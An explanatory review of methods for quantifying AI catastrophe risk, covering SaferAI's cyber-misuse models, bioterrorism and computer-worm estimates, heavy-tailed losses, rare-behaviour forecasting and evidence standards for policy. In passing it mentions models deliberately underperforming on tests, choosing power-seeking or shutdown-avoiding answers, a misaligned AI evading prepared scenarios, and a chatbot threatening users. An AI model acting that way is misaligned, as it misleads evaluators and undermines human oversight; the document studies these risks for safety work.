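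The 1975 study drew intense criticism, and the Commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But it had found that seemingly minor failures contributed more to the risk than the dramatic ones regulators had concentrated on, and the Three Mile Island accident that year developed from such failures. This is good evidence that drawing the tree was useful, though a single accident could not confirm the probabilities.

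### SaferAI's six steps

In December 2025, SaferAI adapted these techniques to AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. The analysts first choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. For cybercrime, this gave 560 combinations. SaferAI discussed them with four security experts and chose nine, ranging from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to state hackers spying on other governments.

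Next they separate attackers, attempts, success and damage, as in the expected-loss formula, and divide the attack itself into stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of real attackers' behaviour. How finely to divide an attack is a matter of judgement, because experts find narrow questions easier to answer, but each division can leave out routes they would have considered if asked about the attack as a whole.

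The third step is to use crime statistics, company reports and past cases to estimate a baseline, which is the risk if attackers made little or no use of AI. An expert then reviews the figures. To test this review, SaferAI secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one expert, who objected to all three.

The analysts then pick indicators of what an AI model can do. SaferAI considered more than 20 security benchmarks and kept two: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition exercises, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. For the fifth step, experts estimate uplift by answering questions such as "If this is the hardest task an AI model can solve, how likely is a criminal group with access to it to complete this stage?" They repeat the estimate for about five levels of difficulty, which gives a curve that analysts can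 use to look up the risk from a new model once they know its score.

The last step is Monte Carlo simulation. Each run uses the ranges that one expert gave, and the computer picks that expert at random.

Eliciting expert estimates of uplift for a single scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. SaferAI approached 43 security experts, and the nine who accepted each had to make about 50 estimates, discuss them with the group and revise them. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five security specialists with different backgrounds. A human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

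### Results for cyber misuse

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates that expected harm was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI in seven of its nine scenarios. Expected harm was significantly higher still if attackers had AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. The paper describes its figures as illustrative and advises against basing decisions on them, so the comparisons between scenarios are more useful than the size of any one increase.

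The rise from current AI was largest for the amateurs' fraudulent emails, because AI can research victims and write personal messages. Across the scenarios, the attack stages that gained most were getting into a network, running malicious code and causing the final damage. In the detailed results, getting higher access rights and moving between machines also gained more than most stages. But the pattern varied a lot, and no single factor drove the increase in every scenario. For instance, a policy that only deterred new attackers would do little where AI mainly makes existing attackers more successful.

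Expected harm fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts wrote that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But the fall was partly an artefact, because the experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Suppose the baseline ransom is probably $1 million but has a 10% chance of being $20 million, for an average of $2.9 million. If an estimator is confident that the ransom with AI would be $1.2 million, the most likely figure rises by a fifth but the average falls by more than half.

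SaferAI could compare human and simulated experts on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. The two panels' probability estimates differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. If they were 70% lower for attackers, attempts and damage, the estimated loss would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, of the human figure. The panels' estimates of the increase in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in places. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low, although it is not known whether the human panel was right. One of its members estimated the risk with AI at a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing that it was lower.

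### Estimates for epidemics and computer worms

Two reports from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, use simpler models. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models only the risk that an individual or a very small group will cause an epidemic with an engineered virus. Righetti multiplies six quantities: the number of people with relevant training, the share who could make a virus, the share who could successfully carry out an attack, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack causes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

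He then asks what would change if AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning. Six biosecurity experts and five superforecasters reviewed his draft and gave their own figures. The table shows central estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets, for a world without further safeguards:

| | Baseline | With this AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
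| Yearly chance, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The 14,000 deaths are an average over many possible years. About 99 years out of 100 would have no such epidemic, and the remaining one could have millions of deaths.

Most of the increase comes from people who could not have made a virus before. Righetti estimates that AI would double the share of trained laboratory biologists who could make one. There are over a hundred times as many science graduates, and the share of them who could make one would rise from 1% to 11%. Those who could would also be twice as likely to try, so their attempts would rise 22-fold.

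The reviewers' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they read Righetti's reasoning and estimates before giving their own. Some individual ranges did not overlap. The experts' median probability of an epidemic tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. These changes are hard to reconcile unless the experts thought the additional attacks would be much less deadly. Righetti considers the evidence weakest on how many people would want to attack and whether their virus would spread.

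AI in mid-2025 had probably not reached Righetti's threshold, since the results of the trial with laboratory novices, most of them undergraduates, were compatible with a gain of at most about 6 percentage points. But AI models have improved since. For systems that do reach the threshold, Righetti recommends targeted safeguards that preserve AI's benefits for science and medicine, and compares them to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars.

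Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, study malicious programs that spread by themselves and destroy data. They estimate that two such worms in 2017 did about $1 billion (WannaCry) and $10 billion (NotPetya) of damage. The hardest part of making a worm like these is finding an exceptionally powerful way to break into widely used software. Suppose AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers find one with three months' work, and anyone could download that AI without safeguards. The model implies that expected damage would then rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

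They also directly asked security experts and superforecasters about the total risk, and their answers implied a three- to fivefold increase. The median expert expected AI to have this ability in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti write that those forecasts "now appear conservative" because Anthropic's Mythos model brought a dramatic improvement in 2026. An estimate of a capability's effects can therefore be sound even when the forecast of its arrival is years too late.

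### Steps that succeed or fail together

All these models multiply probabilities, which can go badly wrong if the uncertainties are related. Suppose an attack has two steps, and an analyst thinks each one's probability of success is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. If the two uncertainties are independent, both steps succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. But if both probabilities depend on how capable one AI model is, they will be high together or low together:

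0.5 × (0.9 × 0.9) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.41

The difference grows with the number of steps, even though each step still succeeds half the time on average:

| Steps | Probabilities independent | Probabilities move together |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 5 | 3% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |

When an attacker has alternative routes and needs only one to work, assuming independence instead overstates the chance of success. With two routes, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75% if the uncertainties are independent and 59% if they are positively correlated.

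In their report on an expert workshop, Jackson and colleagues think the parameters in a risk model are likely to be strongly correlated, since an AI model that is good at writing malicious software will probably also be good at hiding it. Most current risk models nevertheless assume the parameters are independent. One reason is that estimating the correlations takes a lot of work, as five parameters have ten pairwise correlations and ten parameters have 45. SaferAI captures some of the dependence by tying the steps to benchmark scores and by drawing all the values in a simulation run from the same expert, so one person's pessimistic answers stay together. Its method still leaves out some important links, such as the likelihood that more criminals will try an attack once it starts to work.

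A Bayesian network can represent such links. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with a table giving the probability of each event for every combination of its direct causes. In the two-step example, arrows would run from the AI model's capability to both steps. If the first step succeeds, the model is probably capable, so the chance that the second succeeds rises from 50% to 82% (0.41 / 0.5). Analysts can update the network in the same way when a new test result or incident report arrives.

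SaferAI already uses a simple Bayesian network to combine its estimates. Jackson and colleagues compare its approach with a proposal from some of the same researchers to use larger networks to decide whether AI-enabled cyber threats have crossed a threshold that should trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. SaferAI's scenarios follow particular attacks in detail and produce a loss in dollars, which helps a security team see which stage to defend. The larger networks leave out much of that detail but include defences and other conditions across the whole system. Their probability tables grow quickly, since an event with eight yes-or-no causes needs 256 probabilities. They also cannot directly represent feedback, such as attackers changing tactics after defenders respond, because the arrows linking causes to effects must not form a loop.

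The choice of model depends partly on the decision it will inform. A regulator choosing between two defences needs to know which one removes more risk, and two models can give the same ranking while producing very different estimates of total risk. Enforcing a safety limit requires an estimate of the total that is either accurate or deliberately cautious. Jackson and colleagues expect analysts to need several models and recommend comparing the results. Agreement between the models would be reassuring only to the extent that they relied on different benchmarks and experts.

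### When the model is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg have pointed out that a very small probability is only as trustworthy as the argument that produced it. Suppose analysts calculate that a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, but there is a 1% chance that their model is wrong and the true figure is one in a hundred. The probability is then:

0.99 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/100 ≈ 1/10,000

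This is about a hundred times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. Refining the model until it gave one in a billion would hardly change the answer. Larger estimates are less sensitive to possible error. If Righetti's baseline of 0.15% had a 1% chance of being wrong and the true figure were then 10%, the combined risk would be 0.25%. Nobody can measure the chance that a model is wrong, so this calculation cannot give a regulator the true risk and is mainly a reason to distrust a developer who reports a tiny risk.

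Test scores that understate a model's ability could also distort every estimate based on them. This can happen if testers fail to draw out the model's full ability or if the model deliberately does badly. SaferAI expects that the chance of this would outweigh every other parameter if its risk models included it. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they examined, including nuclear power and aviation, combine estimated probabilities with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. These guarantees reduce reliance on the estimates, but AI developers cannot yet provide them.

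Models can also leave out scenarios. Engineers sometimes add a "leak" term to a tree, a small probability for causes they have not listed, but SaferAI sets it to zero for simplicity. It also favours attacks with precedents, arguing that new kinds will probably make up little of the risk over the next 12 months. Workshop participants thought that many current models effectively give a lower bound on risk, because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen. This is plausible for total risk but not for each scenario. For example, SaferAI assumes that defences stay the same while attackers' AI improves, so it leaves out one of AI's main security benefits and may overstate the harm from the attacks it covers.

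### Whether to ask for the total directly

One commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* doubted that splitting the problem into parts helps. He argued that security experts would give better estimates if SaferAI described the AI model to them and asked directly for the yearly damage. They could then allow for more attackers taking up a profitable crime, or for companies improving their defences after heavy losses, both of which a fixed formula omits. He added that if experts agree on the narrow questions but not on the total, a formula chosen by the organisers only hides their disagreement.

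SaferAI replied that experts asked for the total risk may each be imagining a different attack. It also pointed to a textbook on elicitation that cites studies in which splitting the question gave better answers, though it conceded that these studies are old and may not apply to its models. A single total would also not show where the risk comes from, which defenders need to know. SaferAI would like to use both methods but has lacked the time and money.

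Halstead and Righetti used both kinds of question and got results of the same order of magnitude. But they had only 17 to 21 respondents in each round, all of whom had read an earlier version of the report. A better test would give each kind of question to a separate group.

### Checking the models against events

Analysts can only partly check models of AI catastrophe, because no such catastrophe has happened and the models are meant to help prevent one. An insurer, by contrast, can compare a model of flood damage with decades of floods. When SaferAI summarised its models, it had not yet compared them with real incidents. That comparison will get harder, because criminals are adopting AI without announcing it and there may soon be no AI-free attacks to serve as a baseline.

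Some of the steps are testable, however. SaferAI hopes to publish predictions before uplift trials begin, so that the results can prove them wrong. One of its models predicts that each ransomware gang will attempt substantially more attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench, an increase large enough for security companies to notice. Not seeing this increase would be strong evidence against this part of the model, while seeing it would be weaker support, because ransomware can increase for other reasons.

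Analysts can also vary each input to see how much the result changes. If an input barely affects the result, an error in it matters little. These checks can reveal that a model is unstable, but a model that passes them may still be wrong.

Some workshop participants worried that, with so little data, adding detail would give a false sense of accuracy. Halstead and Righetti reply that their figures are only guides to the order of magnitude, and that explicit estimates with wide ranges are better than intuition alone. SaferAI argues that published numbers let critics find where they disagree. This is a good reason to publish the models but a weak one for putting their results into law, because a legal limit needs a figure that people can rely on.

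The method does not suit every harm. SaferAI designed it for harms with an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable result, and does not claim that it works for bias or job losses. When thousands of employers each hire slightly fewer graduates, analysts have no attacks to count and no stages at which an attack could fail. Loss of control is an intermediate case because analysts can describe a sequence of steps but have no baseline without AI. SaferAI is pursuing a more qualitative approach to that risk.

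## Estimating losses that are rare or have never occurred

The worst harms that people fear from AI have not happened, so analysts cannot estimate their frequency or size from past cases. Many of the useful ideas come from insurers and climate economists, who faced the same problem earlier.

### What a quiet record proves

Suppose a type of disaster has the same probability, p, every year. The chance of seeing none in n years is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has dropped to 5%. Unless the record is very short, it is close to the 3/n that limits what a medical trial without injuries can show:

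upper bound on yearly probability ≈ 3 / n

Thirty years without a disaster are still consistent with an annual probability as high as 10%. Lowering that upper bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 years without a disaster.

The bound is the highest probability that fits the record reasonably well, so it is much too high to be a best guess. Laplace's rule of succession gives a single estimate, 1/(n + 2) after n quiet years, or about 3% after thirty. But the rule uses only n, so after four quiet years it gives 17% for both a computer worm and an alien invasion.

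Both formulas work only if the years resemble each other. Chatbots have been widely used for only four years, and the exact upper bound on the annual probability of a loss after four years without one is 53%. An analyst who counts only the time since models could do a week's programming has less than a year of data, which rules out almost nothing. Estimates of pandemic risk have the same problem. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) warns that the intervals between past pandemics are a poor guide to today's risk, because people now travel much more.

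Analysts sometimes lengthen a record by counting places as well as years. If 100 countries each go 30 years without the disaster, the record covers 3,000 country-years, which would lower the bound to 0.1% per country per year. This works for house fires, but not for a disaster that one faulty AI model could cause in all 100 countries at once, because the record is then closer to 30 observations than to 3,000.

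### When a few losses make up most of the total

Even a perfect estimate of how often disasters happen would leave their size unknown. The standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss larger than x is:

P(loss > x) = (smallest loss / x)^exponent

A lower exponent means a heavier tail. With the smallest loss set at 1:

| Exponent | Median loss | Mean loss | Share of the total from the largest 1% of losses |
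|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 3 | 22% |
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 11 | 66% |
| 1 or less | 2 or more | infinite | not defined |

The median barely changes down the table while the mean rises from 1.5 to infinity, so an analyst who looked only at typical losses could hardly tell a mild hazard from a ruinous one.

The average of past losses also tends to be lower than the true mean. If the exponent is 1.1 and the smallest loss is $1 million, the true mean is $11 million, but 93% of losses are below it. In a sample of 100 losses, there is an even chance that the largest is under $92 million. A sample whose largest loss is $92 million would average about $5 million, less than half the true mean. An insurer who based premiums on that sample would charge too little, and would profit for years before a large loss bankrupted it.

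Real losses are finite, since an epidemic can kill at most everyone alive. But when the exponent is below 1, the average depends mainly on that limit. Suppose epidemics of some kind kill at least 1,000 people and the exponent is 0.5. The average is 5.7 million deaths if the worst case is 8 billion, but 1.8 million if something would always stop an epidemic at 800 million. Data on ordinary epidemics could not show which limit is right.

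### Taleb's case against single-number forecasts

Taleb and colleagues argue that a single outcome of a heavy-tailed process is very weak evidence about the quality of a forecast, even when the forecast comes true. They therefore think many research groups were mistaken to publish a single figure for COVID-19 deaths early in the pandemic, and critics were mistaken to attack those groups later for getting it wrong. Deaths in past pandemics, they report, follow a distribution with a tail exponent below 1.

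Forecasting an average depends on the law of large numbers, which is that a sample's average approaches the true mean as the sample grows. When tails are heavy, this happens extremely slowly. With a tail exponent of about 1.13, an analyst would need 100 trillion observations to get an average as reliable as one from 30 observations of a bell curve. As a rule of thumb, Taleb and colleagues treat any quantity with an exponent of 2.5 or less as impossible to forecast in practice. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, gives the same rule, but one of those colleagues, Pasquale Cirillo, wrote that passage, so it is not independent support.

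They also explain where heavy tails can come from. An epidemic or a computer worm grows by multiplication:

final size = starting size × e^g

Here g is the total growth over the period. If g follows an exponential distribution, which is not itself heavy-tailed, the final size follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1 divided by the average of g. The average final size is twice the starting size when g averages 0.5, ten times when g averages 0.9, and infinite when g averages 1. A modest error in estimating growth can therefore cause a very large error in estimating damage. This matters for AI because several of the feared harms spread in this way.

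They also criticize forecasting tournaments, where most questions are about whether something will happen. Unlike a probability, which cannot exceed 1, a loss has no fixed upper limit. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 10% chance to an accident that kills more than 50 people. If the death tolls of such accidents follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.5, the expected toll is 15 deaths. If the exponent is 1.1, it is 55. Even a perfect score on the yes-or-no question would not help a regulator choose between these two estimates.

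The criticism is right about single questions, but it doesn't rule out asking forecasters, because an organiser can ask about several sizes of disaster and work out the exponent from the answers. If a panel gives a 1% chance to an event with over a million deaths and 0.3% to one with over ten million, the implied exponent is 0.52 and the mean is infinite. If the second answer is 0.05%, the exponent is 1.3 and the mean is finite. Nobody can check which of the two answers is better calibrated.

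Taleb and colleagues prefer to estimate the tail directly from extreme events. Engineers in the Netherlands do this when they design dykes, using the highest sea levels on record and a model of still higher ones. For threats to survival that can spread through a whole system, Taleb and colleagues would also reverse the burden of proof and require "evidence of no harm". Both proposals are hard to apply to AI. There are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a tail exponent, and by the 3/n bound, gathering evidence of no harm for a new technology would take a long time. Taken literally, the second proposal could block a useful system indefinitely. Limiting it to systemic threats that can spread helps, because it would then cover a model that can design viruses but not one that sometimes misjudges loan applications.

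### The dismal theorem

Climate economists have argued over how heavy tails affect cost-benefit analysis. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved what he called a dismal theorem. Under certain conditions, people today should give up an infinite amount to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future.

The first of the proof's two ingredients is how much people value extra consumption when they are poor. Under a common assumption, an extra unit is worth 1/C², where C is the level of consumption, so someone whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of its earlier level values an extra unit 100 times as much as before.

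The other is uncertainty about how widely future consumption could vary. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve. If economists knew how wide the curve was, terrible outcomes would be too improbable to matter much. But they have to estimate the width from limited data. Allowing for errors in that estimate turns the bell curve into a distribution with heavier tails, in which the probability of a fall shrinks only as a power of its size. More data make the tails thinner, but they stay heavier than a bell curve's with any finite amount of data.

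As losses get larger, the value of extra consumption then grows faster than their probability shrinks. Suppose the probability that the logarithm of consumption falls by y is proportional to y to the power −10. When y doubles from 10 to 20, the outcome becomes about 1,000 times less likely, but an extra unit of consumption becomes nearly 500 million times more valuable. The expected value of an extra unit of consumption, added up over all possible outcomes, is therefore infinite.

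By the time y reaches 10, consumption is 1/22,000 of today's level and everyone has starved, so Weitzman removes the infinity by setting a minimum. He ties it to the value that a society places on its own survival. Ordinary estimates put the value of one human life at roughly 100 times a person's consumption, and civilisation might be worth far more per person. The answer then depends heavily on a number that nobody knows:

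| Value of survival, as a multiple of consumption | Share of consumption worth giving up to remove a 0.5% chance of destruction |
|---|---|
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

Weitzman gives the middle figure, and the others follow from his formula. No government would spend 83% of its country's consumption to prevent one such risk, and several such risks would soon exhaust the budget.

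William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied the same year in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009). He concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many kinds of uncertainty do not meet. He argued more fully in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) that if losing all consumption is infinitely bad, society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision has a million zeros after the decimal point. People do not behave like that, and it is hard to see why they should.

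Nordhaus also checked whether real economic disasters have tails heavy enough to make the expected loss of welfare infinite. Using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, he looked at falls in output per person of more than 15% over ten years. The tail exponent of these falls was about 4.2, or 2.4 for the very largest. With an exponent of 3, the expected loss would be infinite only if people were far more averse to risk than economists normally find. This is useful evidence about ordinary disasters but weaker evidence about a global one, because a country in collapse can receive aid and trade from countries that are not.

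His most useful objection is that the theorem leaves out policy, while a decision should depend on the difference a policy makes. If the worst asteroids would destroy the Earth whatever anyone did, they would be irrelevant to how much to spend on deflecting asteroids.

*Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009) answers the first reply. Weitzman says he cares more about the basic ideas than the mathematics. He points out that Nordhaus objects to a way of valuing consumption that Nordhaus uses in all his own models. He also shows that the policy advice drawn from standard climate models changes greatly when economists change how they extrapolate damage to high temperatures, a sensitivity that remains after the infinity is removed.

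Weitzman seems right that the estimate is sensitive to assumptions about extreme outcomes, and Nordhaus seems right that the expected loss need not be infinite. Nordhaus suggests a way to test whether the rarest events affect a decision. Suppose planners are deciding how far from a geological fault people may build. They first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year, then repeat the calculation with thresholds of 0.1%, 0.01% and lower. If the safe distance settles at 100 metres, the rarest earthquakes don't affect the decision. If it keeps growing to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, the answer depends on where the planners stop. An analyst can do the same with an AI risk model by raising the maximum death toll it includes and checking whether the recommended policy changes.

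Both economists briefly mention AI as another possible catastrophe, Weitzman as "runaway computer systems" and Nordhaus as "robotic enslavement". Weitzman would judge each case by how much prior knowledge limits the plausible damage. For example, astronomers know a lot about the orbits of asteroids and how often large ones have hit the Earth. Nordhaus thinks 400,000 years of ice-core data rule out warming of more than about 12°C from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Nobody has a comparable record for AI, which makes the worst cases harder to dismiss.

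But heavy tails do not automatically favour strict rules. Weitzman asks how the dangers of climate change compare with those of proposed remedies such as nuclear power, and the same question applies to restrictions on AI. Slowing AI could delay vaccines or defences against some other catastrophe, and the losses from that delay may also have heavy tails.

### Extrapolating from a model's most dangerous answers

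Researchers can collect plenty of data on how an AI model behaves because they can question it hundreds of thousands of times, which nobody can do with a society. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses such data to predict how a model will behave when it receives many more requests than its testers sent.

A model's answers vary, so a request that it refuses 9,999 times may succeed on the next attempt. Jones and colleagues use the term "elicitation probability" for the chance that a given request produces the unwanted behaviour. They measure it by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. This makes a test informative even if the model never misbehaves in it, because some of the refused requests are much more likely than others to produce the behaviour.

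They then take the ten requests with the highest probabilities and convert each probability p to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score should decline in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit that line and extend it. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and the most dangerous of 1,000 succeeds once in 1,000. Extending the line gives a predicted success rate of about 1 in 180 for the most dangerous of 10,000 requests and 1 in 50 for the most dangerous of 100,000.

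To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of the requests and compared these with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast for the most dangerous request was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. When they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000, the share rose to 86%. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

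These are good results for such small samples, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. With only ten data points, one unusual request can change the slope of the line.

The method also forecast fairly accurately how often a model would choose multiple-choice answers that involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The model may not make the same choices when it acts as an agent with real tools.

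Small probabilities add up when a model has many users. If each of 500,000 requests has a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is over 99%. A developer could use this kind of forecast to judge whether a safeguard that works in testing will hold after release. But companies handle billions of requests a day, and Jones and colleagues tested their method only up to about a thousandfold increase in the number of requests. They also assumed that later requests would resemble the test requests, whereas a determined attacker changes approach after each refusal.

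A forecast of harmful answers describes a hazard, not a risk. To extend the method to social harm, analysts would need data on the ten worst of a large number of AI disasters, and some assurance that future disasters would come from the same distribution. But they can use the forecast as one input to a model of the steps from capability to harm.

### Inventing disasters and pricing them

When there are no past cases to sample, analysts can write hypothetical scenarios. *Dark Speculation* proposes doing this routinely. It divides possible catastrophes into those that nobody has imagined, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that have occurred. Writing scenarios moves catastrophes from the first group to the second before they happen.

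Terrorism insurance provides a precedent. The US Treasury asks insurers to estimate what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive material from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and it specifies the date, time and wind direction. No such attack has occurred, but insurers can estimate property damage, lost business and claims by injured workers because they know which buildings they cover.

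For AI, *Dark Speculation* proposes that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate group of underwriters estimate how often each might happen and what it would cost. An agency would combine their figures with data on real events, publish the result and commission another scenario. Separating the jobs matters because a writer who has spent weeks making a disaster vivid may come to think it likely, while independent underwriters can still give it a probability close to zero. The paper concedes, however, that overanxious underwriters could trigger a needless ban.

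The Atlanta exercise supports only half of this plan. Insurers use it mainly to estimate losses, while the plan for AI also needs frequencies, which are much harder to estimate. Precise details help insurers add up the damage but make the frequency harder to estimate, because a bomb at one corner on one morning has practically no chance of happening. Underwriters would have to decide how wide a class of attacks each scenario represents, and avoid counting the same attack under two scenarios.

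To combine the estimates, *Dark Speculation* uses a standard insurance model, in which total losses are the sum of a random number of events of random size. If underwriters expect a certain disaster once in 50 years at a cost of $20 billion, it adds $400 million a year to the expected loss. The paper compares this estimate with that of an analyst who does not speculate and notices only some imaginable risks. If she had a 25% chance of noticing this one, her estimate would be on average $300 million a year too low. She would also understate how much losses could vary. Speculation helps most in the early rounds, and its advantage shrinks if other analysts learn to spot such risks on their own.

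The proofs establish less than they seem to, because they measure the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate rather than the true figure. Suppose the underwriters are ten times too pessimistic and the true figure is $40 million. The analyst's average of $100 million is then much closer than their $400 million, but by the formula it is still $300 million too low. The proofs show that leaving out a risk lowers the total, but not that the scenarios are realistic or the prices right.

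The model's assumptions also exclude some of the most worrying cases. They require average losses to be finite and the distribution to have a finite moment-generating function, which rules out fat tails as Weitzman defines them. *Dark Speculation* cites work on more extreme losses, but its own proofs rely on these conditions. It also assumes that disasters arrive independently, whereas real attacks can come in clusters, for instance after someone discovers a new flaw in widely used software. A misaligned AI system might even avoid the scenarios that people had prepared for, which is a reason to keep some of those scenarios secret.

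The most useful product may be the scenarios. If a scenario requires a terrorist to get access to a school laboratory, a government can see where it could intervene, whether the yearly probability is 1% or 0.01%. The mathematical results largely omit this benefit.

Nobody can say how much risk remains unimagined, however many rounds are run. The paper's rule is to commission another scenario as long as its expected benefit exceeds its cost, but that benefit depends on what it will reveal. A long list of disasters with estimated costs could also make officials overconfident, so that they prepare less for anything missing from the list than they would have without one.

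## Choosing policies when the estimates disagree

A government that collects forecasts, risk models and disaster scenarios will often get estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred, and it still has to choose a policy. Some scholars think governments should ignore the most uncertain estimates. Others think a rough estimate is enough for many decisions, because the best policy is often the same over a wide range of probabilities.

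### Whether extinction probabilities should count

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on forecasts of human extinction from AI. They start from the principle that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For instance, a government that restricts open AI models makes everyone who would have used them worse off, and owes those people a reason.

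Estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI rest on personal judgement, because forecasters can't derive them from similar past events or a tested theory. Car insurers can count past accidents, but extinction by AI has no close precedent, and we can't infer from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution whether people will lose control of AI. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but no comparable theory connects AI research to extinction. Personal judgements vary enormously. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

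Track records do not show whom to trust either, because misjudging rare events barely changes a forecaster's Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who states the true probability of every event, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to show that the first is better. If both answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough, but roughly 800 of those would have to concern events with a true probability below 1%, so track records would still not show whom to trust.

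They do not reject all forecasting, and think forecasts of AI milestones or economic effects can be useful to governments.

The usual reply is that a decision implies a probability even when nobody states one. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a $100 billion disaster. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the disaster had less than a 1% chance of happening. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that they are asking for a public justification, and an invented number does not provide one. But people can also ask a government to justify leaving them exposed to a danger.

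Their own advice is harder to defend. They recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. A cheap safeguard that is worthwhile only if the risk is above 0.1% would fail this test. For such measures, the test leads to the same decision as assuming that the risk is negligible. They also assert that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. As one reader commented, it is hard to see how they can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk.

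Another reader pointed out a problem for both sides. A decision depends on how much a measure would change the risk, as Nordhaus argued in his reply to Weitzman. Nobody can work that out from a "10% chance of extinction". Analysts can calculate what the risk from asteroids would be if nobody did anything, but AI has no such baseline because companies already work on controlling their systems in order to sell them.

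Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the published probabilities of extinction cannot support a precise cost-benefit calculation, but this does not mean governments should set policy as if the probability were zero.

### How much evidence to demand

People also disagree about how much evidence governments need before regulating less extreme risks. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI, and said the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". The same year, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued in an essay that governments should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies.

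One good reason for such a standard is that early rules can block benefits. Another is that regulators need to know the marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds to what search engines and textbooks already make possible. If a novice could find the same instructions in a library, restricting the model would achieve little, and screening orders for dangerous DNA would do more.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of evidence favours delay, because the available evidence is not a fair sample of the possible harms. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure. Some disasters happen with no earlier failure on record. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine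 missions before exploding on its tenth, and nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28% per flight.

Casper and colleagues also recall that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. This is a fair warning about motives, but they chose cases in which the alarm turned out to be justified, and a list of false alarms would suggest the opposite lesson.

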